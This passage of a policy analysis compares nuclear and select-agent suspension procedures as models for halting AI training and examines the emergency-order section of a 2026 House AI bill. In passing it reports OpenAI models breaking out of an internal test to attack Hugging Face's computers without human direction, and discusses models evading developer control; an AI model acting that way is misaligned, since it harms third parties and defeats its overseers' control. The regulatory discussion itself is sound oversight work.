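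All work had to stop immediately, except that the laboratory could still handle its vials to count them, which it had to do to fix the problem. An AI halt would need a similar exception, because engineers may have to run a model to find out what went wrong. The exception would need limits, such as a sealed test environment, or a developer could continue much of its research and call it diagnosis.

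The laboratory had a week to confirm in the program's computer system that it had stopped and that its agents were secure. To get its registration back, it had to count every vial, rewrite its inventory procedures, improve its quarterly checks, train everyone with access on the new procedures, and involve the responsible official more closely. The program reserved the right to check all this in person before lifting the suspension.

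The laboratory had five months, until August 11, to finish. If it missed that deadline, the program might revoke its registration, and the laboratory would then have to destroy its agents or transfer them to a registered laboratory. It also had 30 days to appeal in writing.

This letter is clearer than the NRC's standard order about what the recipient must do to restart. An inspector could check most of the conditions. The exception is "greater oversight" by the responsible official, because the letter did not specify how much would be enough. The program could be this precise because the problem was simple. If a model had deceived its developers, officials might not know on the first day what would prove the fault was gone, and might have to start with a short list of tests and add to it.

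### The Army laboratory at Fort Detrick

The best-documented case is from July 2019, when the CDC suspended the registration of the U.S. Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID) at Fort Detrick, Maryland. The suspension stopped all select-agent work at the institute, which studies pathogens such as Ebola and anthrax and develops vaccines and treatments for them.

The trouble began in May 2018, when a flood disabled the steam plant that sterilized the laboratory's wastewater, according to Maryland Matters. The institute modified its procedures and switched to a chemical treatment system. Emails released by the CDC show that its inspectors arranged to visit within days of learning about the damage, planned another visit in September to review the modified procedures, and returned in March 2019. Another inspection followed in June. The suspension came more than a year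 after the flood, and the CDC had been following the problem closely for most of that time.

The wastewater system was only part of the reason. ABC7, a television station, obtained CDC documents that list violations from the 2019 inspections and grade their severity. In one violation graded serious, a worker leaned into a room several times without the required respiratory protection while colleagues worked on a monkey or other primate on a dissection table. Someone else propped open a door while removing a large amount of hazardous waste, which could have let contaminated air reach people without masks. Inspectors also rated as serious the institute's failure to properly check whether its staff understood their training. They found some of these violations by watching video recordings. They rated an inaccurate toxin inventory as moderate and cracks in a ceiling as low.

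U.S. Army (2020) gave a milder account, which attributed many of the problems to the loss of the steam plant and maintained that employees, the public and the environment had never been at risk. The flood explains the wastewater problem, but not the propped door or the missing respirator. The claim about employees is also hard to reconcile with the CDC's finding that the worker without a respirator was exposed to select agents in the air. The Army also said that nobody had detected infectious agents outside the containment areas, which is compatible with the CDC's findings.

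A CDC spokeswoman said the suspension would last until the institute had corrected its deficiencies, according to Army Times' *The CDC shut down an Army lab that's working on an Ebola vaccine* (2019). In November 2019, after another inspection, the CDC let some work resume, but the Army's leaders and the CDC had to review and approve each set of studies. The CDC fully restored the registration on March 27, 2020, after a further visit. The complete stop had lasted about four months, and the whole suspension about eight.

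The gradual restart was a sensible compromise. The CDC could see whether the new procedures worked on a few studies before allowing the rest, and the most valuable research could resume before every repair was finished. An AI law could require a developer to resume with small training runs and get the agency's consent before each larger one.

The suspension did not affect the institute's research on the COVID-19 virus in early 2020, because that virus is not a select agent. This was fortunate, since the country urgently needed the research. But the CDC's order could stop work only with select agents, even though the same respirators and doors protected people from the institute's other pathogens. If an AI law covered only models above a compute threshold, a developer with serious security failures could likewise keep training all its models below the threshold.

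The case is weaker evidence about private companies. USAMRIID belongs to the Army, so one part of the government was stopping another. The institute had no shareholders, and members of Congress could help it get money for repairs. In Roll Call's *Partial safety ban lifted at Army bio lab, lawmakers say* (2020), Senator Chris Van Hollen said Maryland lawmakers had "fought hard" for the resources the institute needed to win CDC approval. A private developer would have to pay for its own repairs while its rivals kept training. Still, the CDC stopped a prestigious military laboratory for months, which suggests it does not reserve the power for small or obscure ones.

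### How often the program suspends anyone

The Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered institutions at the end of 2024 and had approved 8,902 people for access to select agents, according to its annual report. Universities made up 36 percent of the institutions, state or local government laboratories 29 percent, commercial companies 17 percent, federal laboratories 13 percent, and private nonprofits 5 percent. Officials carried out 196 inspections that year and did not revoke any registrations or suspend any, even partially.

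Earlier reports show a few suspensions, most of them partial:

| Year | New suspensions | Other suspensions reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 5 partial | No full suspensions |
| 2019 | 1 full | 3 institutions suspended in total, partially or fully |
| 2020 | None | 1 partial suspension |
| 2024 | None | None |

The Federal Select Agent Program imposed five new partial suspensions in 2018, which a list of only complete shutdowns would omit. The full suspension it counted in 2019 must be USAMRIID's. The program recorded no new suspensions in 2020, so the partial one it reported that year had begun earlier. The letter of March 2021 shows that at least one more full suspension followed USAMRIID's.

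Even in 2018, the busiest of these years, the program newly suspended only about one institution in fifty, assuming it had roughly as many institutions then as in 2024. Suspension is rare, but most institutions never come close to meeting the guidance's criteria for it. A laboratory usually has to present an imminent danger, or fail repeatedly, before officials stop all its work.

Reported releases far outnumber suspensions. The program received 273 reports of releases in 2024, but the term covers incidents in which no pathogen leaves the building, such as a needlestick, a bite from an infected animal, or a spill outside a safety cabinet. Unregistered laboratories sent in 190 of the reports, often because staff had handled a patient's sample before anyone knew what was in it. The program had no registration to suspend in those cases.

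Registered institutions reported the other 83. Of all 273 releases, 231 exposed workers to a select agent. Laboratories provided medical monitoring or treatment to 945 people, only 69 of whom worked at registered institutions. Nobody became ill. The guidance lists a release that infects someone as a reason for suspension, so the lack of suspensions is consistent with that standard.

The program also reports that, since it began in 2003, select-agent work in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among laboratory workers and no illness or death among the public. This is good evidence that the laboratories have avoided catastrophe, although it does not cover illness among workers over the whole period. It is much weaker evidence that suspensions are the reason, because the laboratories also have sealed rooms, trained staff and regular inspections. The counts also do not show whether a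 laboratory ever gave up its registration to avoid enforcement. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 institutions withdrew. All three that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed select agents. That may well be true, but a laboratory trying to avoid enforcement could give the same reason.

Still, these reports are more informative than the NRC's enforcement totals, because they count suspensions separately from fines and notices. The public has to wait for them, though, and the 2024 report came out on September 10, 2025, according to CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*. The names of suspended laboratories may also stay secret, and the CDC cited national security when it declined to explain the USAMRIID shutdown. Secrecy is easier to defend for stored pathogens, whose location could help a thief, than for an AI company that is already well known. An AI agency could probably name the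 company and the reason for a halt without revealing how to exploit the weakness.

### When the inspectors are sent home

A lapse in federal funding can delay the program's inspection reports. In 2025 the program issued 164 final reports, with a target of 30 business days for each. Congress let funding for both departments lapse from October 1 to November 12, and staffing fell. As a result, 19 reports took between 38 and 57 business days, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. Every report in the previous three years was on time.

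When inspectors find something urgent, they aim to send an immediate action observation within 10 business days. They sent two in 2025, one after four business days and the other after eight. An observation may stop work or only require the laboratory to change a dangerous practice. The program also tells laboratories about the most significant findings immediately, so the written observation may not be the first warning.

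Eight business days may be an acceptable wait for a laboratory with a broken safety cabinet if someone has already told the staff not to use it, but a training run could change a model considerably in that time. An AI law would need to let officials stop a run before they finished their written findings. It would also need to keep enough officials at work during a lapse in federal funding, because developers would continue training.

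### Stopping research through money or ownership

The federal government can also end biological research by refusing to pay for it. In July 2026 the Trump administration adopted a policy that ends federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen or toxin to make it more harmful, more transmissible, or able to infect new hosts, often to predict how a virus might evolve or to design vaccines. A new federal board will review proposals and advise funding agencies, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease center at the University of Minnesota. The policy also covers certain collaborations with foreign researchers and was due to take effect in mid-November.

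A funding rule is easier to adopt than a licensing law, because the government can attach new conditions to its grants without first making the research illegal. It can also cover pathogens that are not on the select-agent list. But a company that uses its own money can continue the same experiment unless the select-agent rules or another law forbids it. The policy acknowledges this gap and assigns an interagency group to explore further regulation or legislation that could cover privately funded work. A funding rule would be even less useful for frontier AI, because private investors and customers pay for most of the training.

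The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy defines the forbidden research too broadly and will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer argued for spending on safer facilities and training instead. The objection about breadth would apply equally to a licensing law, which also has to define what it covers. But a registration system lets officials stop one unsafe laboratory while a safer one continues the same kind of research, whereas a ban on funding a whole category of research applies to both.

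The government has more direct control over laboratories it owns. USAMRIID's own commander had earlier frozen its select-agent research after officials found problems in how the institute tracked its pathogens. He announced the decision in a memo to employees, and the institute began a full inventory, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *USAMRIID Suspends Select Agent Research*. Because he was in charge of the laboratory, he did not need the CDC to suspend its registration. A federal official could stop a training run on a government supercomputer in much the same way, but has no such authority over a private data center.

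Fort Detrick also shows that one agency can lift a laboratory's suspension while another withholds its funding. In March 2020, the CDC was lifting its suspension and allowing USAMRIID to resume all its work with select agents. At the same time, the Pentagon was withholding about 71 percent of the $104 million in annual funding for USAMRIID and another Army laboratory because of alleged financial mismanagement.

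## Who can undo a stop, and how fast

A company that receives an immediately effective order from the NRC can seek an early ruling on whether the order should stay in force during the case, and a full hearing on whether the NRC should have issued it. A select-agent laboratory gets one written appeal to the department that suspended it. Both can then go to court, but filing a challenge does not by itself allow them to restart work.

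### The motion to set aside

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has made some orders immediately effective since 1962, but for nearly thirty years its rules did not require anyone to hear a challenge quickly. The NRC's *Revisions to Procedures to Issue Orders* (1990) proposed letting companies challenge an order's immediate effect separately at the outset. The agency adopted the change in May 1992.

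The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedure for Imposing Requirements by Order, or for Modification, Suspension, or Revocation* sets out the current steps. The company files a motion with or before its answer to the order. It must argue that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" instead of adequate evidence, and attach affidavits or other proof. NRC staff have five days to reply. A presiding officer, who may be a single judge or a licensing board, then decides. The presiding officer can hear live witnesses, but nobody can use subpoenas or discovery at this stage, so the company cannot force the staff to hand over documents.

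The agency expected these decisions to take about 15 days. In 1992 it declined to make that a binding limit, and the rule now requires only that the decisions be made "expeditiously".

The presiding officer cannot suspend the order while considering the motion. A ruling for the NRC staff is the agency's final action on the order's immediate effect. If the officer rules for the company, the ruling goes to the commissioners and has no effect until they act. The regulation sets no deadline for them, so the company can stay shut down even after winning the motion.

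The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, and STARS Alliance, a group of plant operators, objected to this when the agency revised the rule. They wanted a ruling for the company to take effect unless the staff persuaded the Commission to block it. They also wanted the staff to hand over their investigation report and evidence, and the agency to stop treating willfulness alone as grounds for immediate effect. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015), the agency declined to make these changes, mainly because it had set out only to clarify the rule. The objection to the automatic delay is strong. Once the agency's own judge has found the evidence inadequate, the commissioners should need only a few days to decide whether to keep the stop in force, and an AI law could set that limit.

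### What counts as adequate evidence

Under the 1992 rule, evidence is adequate when the staff have reasonably trustworthy information that would lead "a person of reasonable caution" to believe the charges and think the order necessary. The agency modeled this on probable cause, the standard police must meet to make an arrest. It explained in its 1990 proposal that the staff could rely on an affidavit from an official with no first-hand knowledge of the facts. The presiding officer would not weigh the two sides' evidence and would draw every inference in the staff's favor.

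The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave two main reasons for setting the standard so low. It might have to act before it could finish a full hearing, sometimes against an imminent threat and sometimes when nobody had broken a rule. The recipient still needed some protection against a groundless order, and the standard provided it. The agency also pointed to court decisions that let the government suspend companies from bidding on its contracts on similar evidence. That comparison understates the harm to a licensee, because a suspended contractor can still sell to private customers, while a reactor under a shutdown order earns nothing.

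The agency's judges have applied the test with more care than the 1990 proposal might suggest. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's digest of its cases (2000) describes a 1996 decision about the company Eastern Testing and Inspection. The licensing board required independent corroboration where there was reason to doubt an informant's honesty, and it was wary of corroboration from the informant's relative. It was more willing to trust what an NRC inspector had personally seen. In another case, the Commission held that the staff need only show a reasonable threat of harm, but must have adequate evidence when they issue the order. They can also use later evidence to defend it.

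The FRONTIER Act also uses the words "adequate evidence". If courts read them as the NRC does, an official who had personally examined a developer's monitoring logs would usually have enough to prove what a model did. A tip from a dismissed employee might need other evidence to support it. The harder disputes would be about what the facts mean. A developer might agree that its model had tried to reach an outside network but deny that this made the training run dangerous. The test is little help in choosing between two expert readings of the same log.

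The company must start the challenge and offer evidence against the order, but the staff must persuade the presiding officer that adequate evidence supports the order and that the stop cannot wait. One NRC judge worried that the old wording could be read to put the whole burden of proof on the company, and the agency clarified the rule in 2015.

### How Safety Light lost its motion and got its licenses back

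Safety Light Corporation of Bloomsburg, Pennsylvania, went through much of this process in eleven weeks. On December 10, 2004, NRC staff immediately suspended its two nuclear materials licenses because they were concerned that it had not arranged enough funding for decommissioning, the cleanup after licensed work ends for good. The company requested a hearing and filed its motion to set aside on December 29, according to the NRC.

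A three-judge panel of the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board denied the motion on January 24 (*Denial of Motion to Set Aside Immediate Effectiveness of Order Suspending License*, 2005). The judges found adequate evidence of a willful violation, which was enough to keep the suspension in force. The ruling took 26 days, though the agency had expected 15.

On February 18 the panel directed the staff to investigate claims by Safety Light's customers. Four days later the commissioners lifted the immediate effect of the suspension (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2005). *In the Matter of Safety Light Corporation* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2005) describes their intervention as an "unusual step" under their power to supervise licensing and enforcement. The staff withdrew the whole order on February 25 in a letter, *EA-04-148* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2005).

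The formal challenge failed, and the company got relief because the agency's leaders chose to step in. This kind of supervision can correct a mistake quickly, but it also gives a halted company a reason to lobby those leaders. An AI developer would probably be much better at lobbying than a small manufacturer in Bloomsburg.

### The full hearing

At the full hearing the staff must meet a higher standard. They have to show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that the facts support the order. An order can therefore survive the early challenge and fail later. The presiding officer has less freedom to question the sanction, because the Commission leaves that choice to the agency's discretion. A company that proved a suspension was harsher than necessary might still lose unless it could show that the agency had abused its discretion.

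David Geisen, a former employee at Davis-Besse, won his challenge to an NRC ban only after it had been in force for more than three and a half years. In January 2006 the NRC barred him from the nuclear industry for five years, effective immediately, for his part in submitting information he allegedly knew to be incomplete or inaccurate. He did not contest the immediate effect. A licensing board ruled against the NRC staff in August 2009, and the Commission affirmed the ruling in 2010. By then a jury had convicted Geisen of making false statements to the NRC, so the ban may not have been the only thing keeping him out of work. The staff could not use the verdict to prove their case, because the jury could have convicted him for deliberately avoiding the truth, while the NRC's rule required actual knowledge.

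The NRC is supposed to hold hearings quickly on orders that take effect immediately, but the presiding officer can postpone a hearing for good cause. In January 1993 the NRC suspended Oncology Services Corporation's permission to provide a form of radiation treatment at six sites in Pennsylvania. One ground was the NRC's allegation that staff at one site had failed to notice the previous November that a radioactive source had stayed in a patient's body. The Commission then approved two delays of the hearing, 210 days in total, because information released in the case might have compromised its own investigation and a state criminal one.

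The Commission used the Oncology case to set out five factors for judging such delays: the length of the delay, the reason for it, the harm to the recipient, the risk that the order was a mistake, and whether the recipient has insisted on a prompt hearing. Oncology Services did insist, and the Commission said this deserved strong weight, but the company had not shown any particular harm from waiting. The chance to file an early motion to set aside the order also counted in the agency's favor, because it reduces the risk that a mistaken order stays in force.

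With *In the Matter of Andrew Siemaszko* (2006), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission went further and approved a hearing delay with no end date. Siemaszko was an engineer at Davis-Besse, and the Commission's staff had accused him of deliberately giving incomplete and inaccurate information in records about boric acid on the reactor's vessel head. Federal prosecutors, who had also charged him, feared that he would use the Commission's generous discovery rules to get evidence he could not obtain in a criminal case. The staff's order would not take effect until the hearing was over, so the Commission thought the delay would do him little harm. That reasoning is sensible on those facts, but it would justify much less delay for a company already under a stop.

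Prosecutors could easily become involved in an AI case, for example if a developer's model had broken into another company's computers. An AI law modeled on the NRC's rules would let the government postpone the hearing to protect the prosecution while keeping the halt in force. Congress could instead require the agency to show fresh evidence every few weeks during any delay the government requests.

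Some cases last much longer. Advanced Medical Systems, of Geneva, Ohio, was already contesting its suspension in March 1987, when the Justice Department asked for a delay because of a criminal investigation. The NRC records that the resulting stay lasted until July 1988. A licensing board upheld the staff's action in 1990, the Commission agreed in 1994, and a federal appeals court affirmed in 1995. After eight years, a halted AI model would be obsolete, so a ruling for its developer would be worth little except as a precedent.

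A company that fixes the problem quickly may never get a ruling on whether the order against it was justified. In a related case, the same company complied with an order to clean up its site, and a licensing board held that this question was now moot. AI developers would face the same choice, and most would probably do whatever let them restart soonest. Courts might then say very little about when a halt is lawful.

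### From the NRC to a court

Under section 189 of the Atomic Energy Act and the Hobbs Act, a statute on reviewing agency orders, a company challenges a final NRC order directly in a federal court of appeals. It can sue in Washington, D.C., or in the circuit where it resides or has its principal office. A ruling that upholds an order's immediate effect is final on that point, so the company can seek review without waiting for the full hearing. The court can suspend the order during its review, but the company must normally show that it is likely to win and will suffer irreparable harm.

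A halted developer might also complain that the agency had left its rivals alone. This argument rarely succeeds at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission says that to get further inquiry, a company must show both that the agency treated similar licensees differently and that it had no rational reason to do so.

### Appeals by select-agent laboratories

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Administrative review* gives a suspended laboratory 30 days to appeal to the HHS Secretary, who heads the department that imposed the suspension. The appeal must state its factual basis. The Secretary's decision is final agency action, so the laboratory can sue in federal district court under the Administrative Procedure Act. A judge will usually set the decision aside only if it broke the law or was arbitrary, meaning the department had no reasonable basis for it.

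The rule does not provide for a hearing, an independent judge or a standard of proof, and it sets no deadline for the Secretary. Individuals who lose their approval to work with select agents get 180 days to appeal instead of 30, perhaps because they are less likely than an institution to have a lawyer ready.

| | NRC immediately effective order | CDC suspension of a registration |
| --- | --- | --- |
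| Who hears the challenge | A licensing board or judge within the NRC | The HHS Secretary |
| Time to file | Normally 20 days | 30 days |
| Proof needed to keep the stop | Adequate evidence at first, then a preponderance | None specified for the appeal |
| Time to decide | About 15 days expected on immediate effect, no fixed limit on the full hearing | No fixed limit |
| Stop in force meanwhile | Yes, and even after a ruling for the company until the commissioners act | Yes |
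| Court | Court of appeals | District court |

The NRC's system is better for a company that thinks the agency has made a mistake. The select-agent system may work tolerably because most suspended laboratories want to fix the problem and regain their registration, and a letter listing the conditions for restarting is more useful to them than an appeal. An AI developer with billions of dollars at stake would be much more likely to fight a stop and need something closer to the NRC's system.

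### Why the hearing can come afterward

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone of property without due process, which usually means notice and some kind of hearing first. The Supreme Court has long made an exception for emergencies. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), city officials demanded poultry they considered rotten and stopped the storage company's business when it refused to hand the poultry over. The Court held that the city could seize and destroy the food without a prior hearing, because people might eat it in the meantime and the owner could sue afterward if it had been sound.

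The mine closures in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) are a closer parallel to a halt in AI training. A federal statute let inspectors immediately stop a mining operation that presented an imminent danger to the public or the environment. The Court upheld this power because the statute specified what inspectors should look for and gave mine operators a prompt hearing. An operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days, and a stop generally lapsed after 30 days unless the government held a hearing at or near the mine. This time limit seems better than the NRC's rule because the stop ends if the government delays the hearing too long.

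In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court considered how long the wait could be. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had suspended a bank president after a grand jury indicted him. The law allowed up to 90 days between his request for a hearing and a decision. The Court accepted this, but said that at some point a delay would violate the Constitution. That point depends on how much the delay harms the person, why the government needs it, and how likely the first decision is to be wrong. The NRC's five Oncology factors largely overlap with these.

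In *Mallen*, a grand jury had already found probable cause to indict the bank president, which made an arbitrary suspension less likely. But no independent body would have reviewed the evidence before an agency halted a training run. The developer's losses would also grow quickly, since its rivals could keep training. Both points favor a faster hearing than the bank president got, although the government would argue that a dangerous model justifies more caution than an indicted banker does.

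In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court did find a delay unconstitutional. New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after a test found a drug in his horse. The Court allowed the suspension without a prior hearing, but state law did not assure him a prompt one afterward, so he could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he was at fault. A short AI halt could raise the same problem. If the agency stopped a training run for three weeks and took four to hear the appeal, the developer would never have a useful chance to object.

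By this measure, the select-agent appeal looks more vulnerable than the NRC's. The lack of a deadline is lawful in itself, since the Secretary might rule within days. But a laboratory that waited many months could reasonably argue that the delay had become unconstitutional, especially if the facts were in dispute.

### How far judges defer to the agency

When a nuclear case reaches court, judges tend to trust the agency's technical judgment. In *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), a federal appeals court called the nuclear licensing scheme "virtually unique" in how much responsibility Congress had left to the agency. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the NRC's assumption, made for licensing reactors, that permanent storage of nuclear waste would release no radioactivity. The Court did so because the NRC had acknowledged the uncertainty and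 explained its choice, and it said judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

Predicting what a half-trained AI model might do would seem to qualify for the deference the Court gave the NRC's scientific predictions in *Baltimore Gas*. But the NRC and its predecessor had been studying reactors for decades by then, and a new AI office would have no such record. Its lawyers would have to rely on the quality of the explanation in each case, so the office would have good reason to write its findings carefully even when a halt takes effect within hours.

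*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) reduced a different kind of deference. Until then, courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Now they must decide for themselves what the statute means, though Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion. Under an AI law, a judge would decide independently whether a model built by combining several smaller training runs is a "frontier model", but might still defer to the agency's finding that the model is dangerous. Congress should therefore define the main terms and state plainly which judgments it leaves to officials.

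*SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) matters more for fines than for halts. The Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for fraud in its own hearings, because the defendant had a right to a jury. The NRC also imposes fines through its own procedures, up to an inflation-adjusted maximum of $372,240 per violation, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. Its fines are somewhat easier to defend than the SEC's, since violating a reactor license has no close equivalent among the old common-law claims that juries decided. A stop-work order is safer still, because it resembles an injunction, which judges have traditionally granted without a jury. An AI agency might therefore find it easier to defend a halt than a large fine for the same conduct.

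### Outsiders who want a stop

People who think the NRC has been too lenient have far fewer rights. Under section 2.206, anyone may ask the agency to suspend a license, and a senior official must respond "within a reasonable time" by starting a proceeding or explaining in writing why not. The commissioners can review a refusal on their own initiative within 25 days, but they won't accept requests for review.

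The courts offer little help either. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs for lethal injection. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The Court reasoned that an agency has limited staff and is better placed than a judge to decide which violations to pursue. Appeals courts have since applied this rule to the NRC's refusals under section 2.206.

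Outsiders whom an order may harm can join the case, but the Commission may limit the hearing to whether the facts in the order are true and whether they support the remedy, so a neighbor could not usefully argue that the order is too mild. Outsiders gain somewhat more influence once admitted as parties. In a 1994 case about the company Sequoyah Fuels, a licensing board held that the staff could not relax a contested order during the hearing unless the presiding officer reviewed the change with input from every party.

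There is a decent case for some of this imbalance. A stop imposes immediate costs on a particular company, and an agency that had to litigate every demand for a stop would have little time for inspections. But the agency therefore faces challenges mainly when it acts. A judge can review the evidence within weeks if officials wrongly halt a reactor, but the public may have no remedy if they wrongly leave one running.

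An AI law could narrow the gap without letting every critic shut down a training run. Congress could give a company's employees and outside evaluators the right to a written decision from the agency within, say, ten days of reporting a serious danger. A court could enforce that deadline without judging the danger. The agency could still refuse to halt the run, but it would have to put its reasons on record while the run could still be stopped.

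### Does the government owe a halted firm money?

The Fifth Amendment also requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. If officials seized a company's chips and used them for a federal project, the company would have a strong claim. A halt leaves the chips, weights and data with their owner, so a court would ask whether the restriction goes far enough to amount to a taking.

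Courts usually decide whether a restriction on property is a taking by applying the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). They consider how much the owner has lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and the character of the government's action. Temporary restrictions seldom qualify as takings. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. The government also has wide freedom to prevent harm to others, even by destroying property. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia made landowners cut down red cedars that carried a disease fatal to apple crops, and the Court did not require the state to pay for the trees' value.

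A developer would therefore probably lose a claim over a halt of a few weeks or months. It could argue that it had invested billions before any licensing law existed, which would give it a stronger case than the company that built its reactor near Detroit "at its own risk". Chips also lose value quickly, so a halt lasting years might destroy most of the value of what the developer had bought. Ordering a developer to delete a model's weights without compensating it would be harder to defend than ordering it to stop changing them, though *Miller* suggests the government could win even then if the danger was real.

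The Atomic Energy Act draws a similar line. It provides compensation for plants that the government takes over, but generally not for electricity that a licensee could not sell during a safety shutdown. A company that proves a suspension was groundless gets its license back but usually not its lost income, because federal law largely shields the government from damages for officials' policy judgments. Congress could promise to compensate AI developers for halts that a court later finds baseless. That would be fairer to developers, but officials worried about a bill for billions of dollars might put safety at risk by waiting for more proof.

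## How the AI bills of 2026 would order a halt

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to stop training a frontier model. The section takes up 17 of the 74 pages in the sponsors' print (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote the bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026. They drew it from the Great American AI Act, a much broader draft they had published in June, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

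The bill would require the largest developers to submit to outside auditors, called independent verification organizations. Only the auditors would need a federal license, and developers could train without permission. An emergency order under section 8 would therefore interrupt work that had been legal until then, and the Secretary would need grounds for each order.

### What the Secretary has to find

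The Secretary must find that a developer's work on a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the work will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, not counting falls in share prices. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model helps someone make certain kinds of weapons, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

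"Imminent" is less demanding than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a risk can be present long before any harm occurs. If a model could help terrorists build a weapon next year, the Secretary could argue that the risk exists today. A developer would reply that Congress must have meant something by the word "imminent". The Secretary probably has the better argument, because courts usually follow a statute's own definitions. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

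The break-in at Hugging Face would have met the test's conduct requirement, because OpenAI's models attacked another company's computers without human direction. The Secretary would still have had to find a material risk that such a model would cause harm on the much larger scale the bill requires. That finding is plausible for a model with strong hacking skills, but OpenAI could have disputed it.

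The Secretary could not halt a developer's training solely because the developer broke the bill's other rules, whereas the CDC and the NRC can both act on violations alone. A very large developer that violates most of the auditing rules would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General could ask a court to make it comply. Under section 8, a developer that hid its test results might make it harder for the Secretary to prove the risk that would justify a halt.

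The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with the facts and the main reasons. If the Commerce Department has published methods for judging such risks, the Secretary must first apply them in a technical assessment. The Secretary must also consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but can overrule that official.

An auditor that discovers an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years have these auditors. Section 8 itself has no revenue test, so the Secretary could halt a small company that trained a frontier model, but might have no auditor there to give a warning.

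### What an order can cover

An order can suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use, in whole or in part. Internal use matters because OpenAI's models were in a test inside the company when they broke out. The Secretary can also make the restriction depend on safeguards, for example by allowing training to continue only while the model has no network connection and its monitoring is working. Such an order would work much like a technical specification in a reactor license, except that the Secretary could impose it only after concluding that a catastrophic risk already existed.

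Every order must name the developer and the model, describe what creates the risk, set a timeline for compliance and state the criteria for lifting the order. It must also describe any repair that could remove the risk, although the Secretary can order a halt even when nobody knows of one. These requirements are a clear improvement on the NRC's standard form and on the June letter to Anthropic.

The order also binds the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of it and takes part in the forbidden work. A cloud company that rented out the chips would probably have to stop once it received notice. The definition of "affiliate" seems to contain a mistake. It covers only companies linked "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a direct parent or subsidiary. A parent that knowingly took over the run would still be bound as a participant, and the drafters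 could easily correct the definition.

A developer could not avoid the order by changing the model slightly. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order also covers any model made by altering the original's weights, including by fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) or merging it with another model. It also covers any later model trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. This rule has no compute threshold, so it would cover a small model that learned mainly from a halted large one. The order would not normally stop a rival that had trained its own model on the halted model's outputs, because the rival is not a party to the order.

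The same default could hinder repairs. Engineers often fix a model's behavior by training it further, which changes the weights, and an order suspending all development would forbid that. The Secretary would need to write an exception for supervised repairs, which Section 8 allows but does not require. A similar exception let a suspended laboratory count its vials in 2021.

### 45 days, then 90 at a time

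The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The Secretary can issue it on only a preliminary determination that the risk exists, before anyone has prepared a technical assessment. The developer normally gets notice first, with a chance to fix the problem and to be heard. If the danger is too immediate for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing and, promptly after the order, give the developer a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary cannot skip the notice because the misconduct was willful, although the general federal law on licenses allows that.

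The developer has 10 days after being served with the provisional order to request an expedited hearing. The Secretary, or a hearing officer chosen by the Secretary, must hold the hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of receiving the request, and so no later than 40 days after service. The provisional order lapses 45 days after service unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order.

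An early request can shorten this, because the provisional order also lapses seven days after the decision if that comes first. A request on day 0 forces a decision by day 30 and ends the provisional order by day 37. Here is the schedule if the Secretary takes all the time allowed and issues no final order:

| Developer requests a hearing on | Secretary must decide by | Provisional order lapses on |
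| --- | --- | --- |
| Day 0 | Day 30 | Day 37 |
| Day 4 | Day 34 | Day 41 |
| Day 8 | Day 38 | Day 45 |
| Day 10 | Day 40 | Day 45 |
| No request | No hearing | Day 45 |

A request therefore guarantees an earlier end if it is made before day 8, but not if it is made in the last three days. A quick decision also brings the end forward. If the Secretary ruled on day 12, for example, the provisional order would lapse on day 19.

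The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in effect, and only after making the full written finding. If the developer has requested a hearing, the Secretary must decide that first. If it hasn't, the final order can come as early as day 11. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time. Each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at the time. If the final order came on day 45, keeping a model halted for a full year would take three renewals and four written findings in all.

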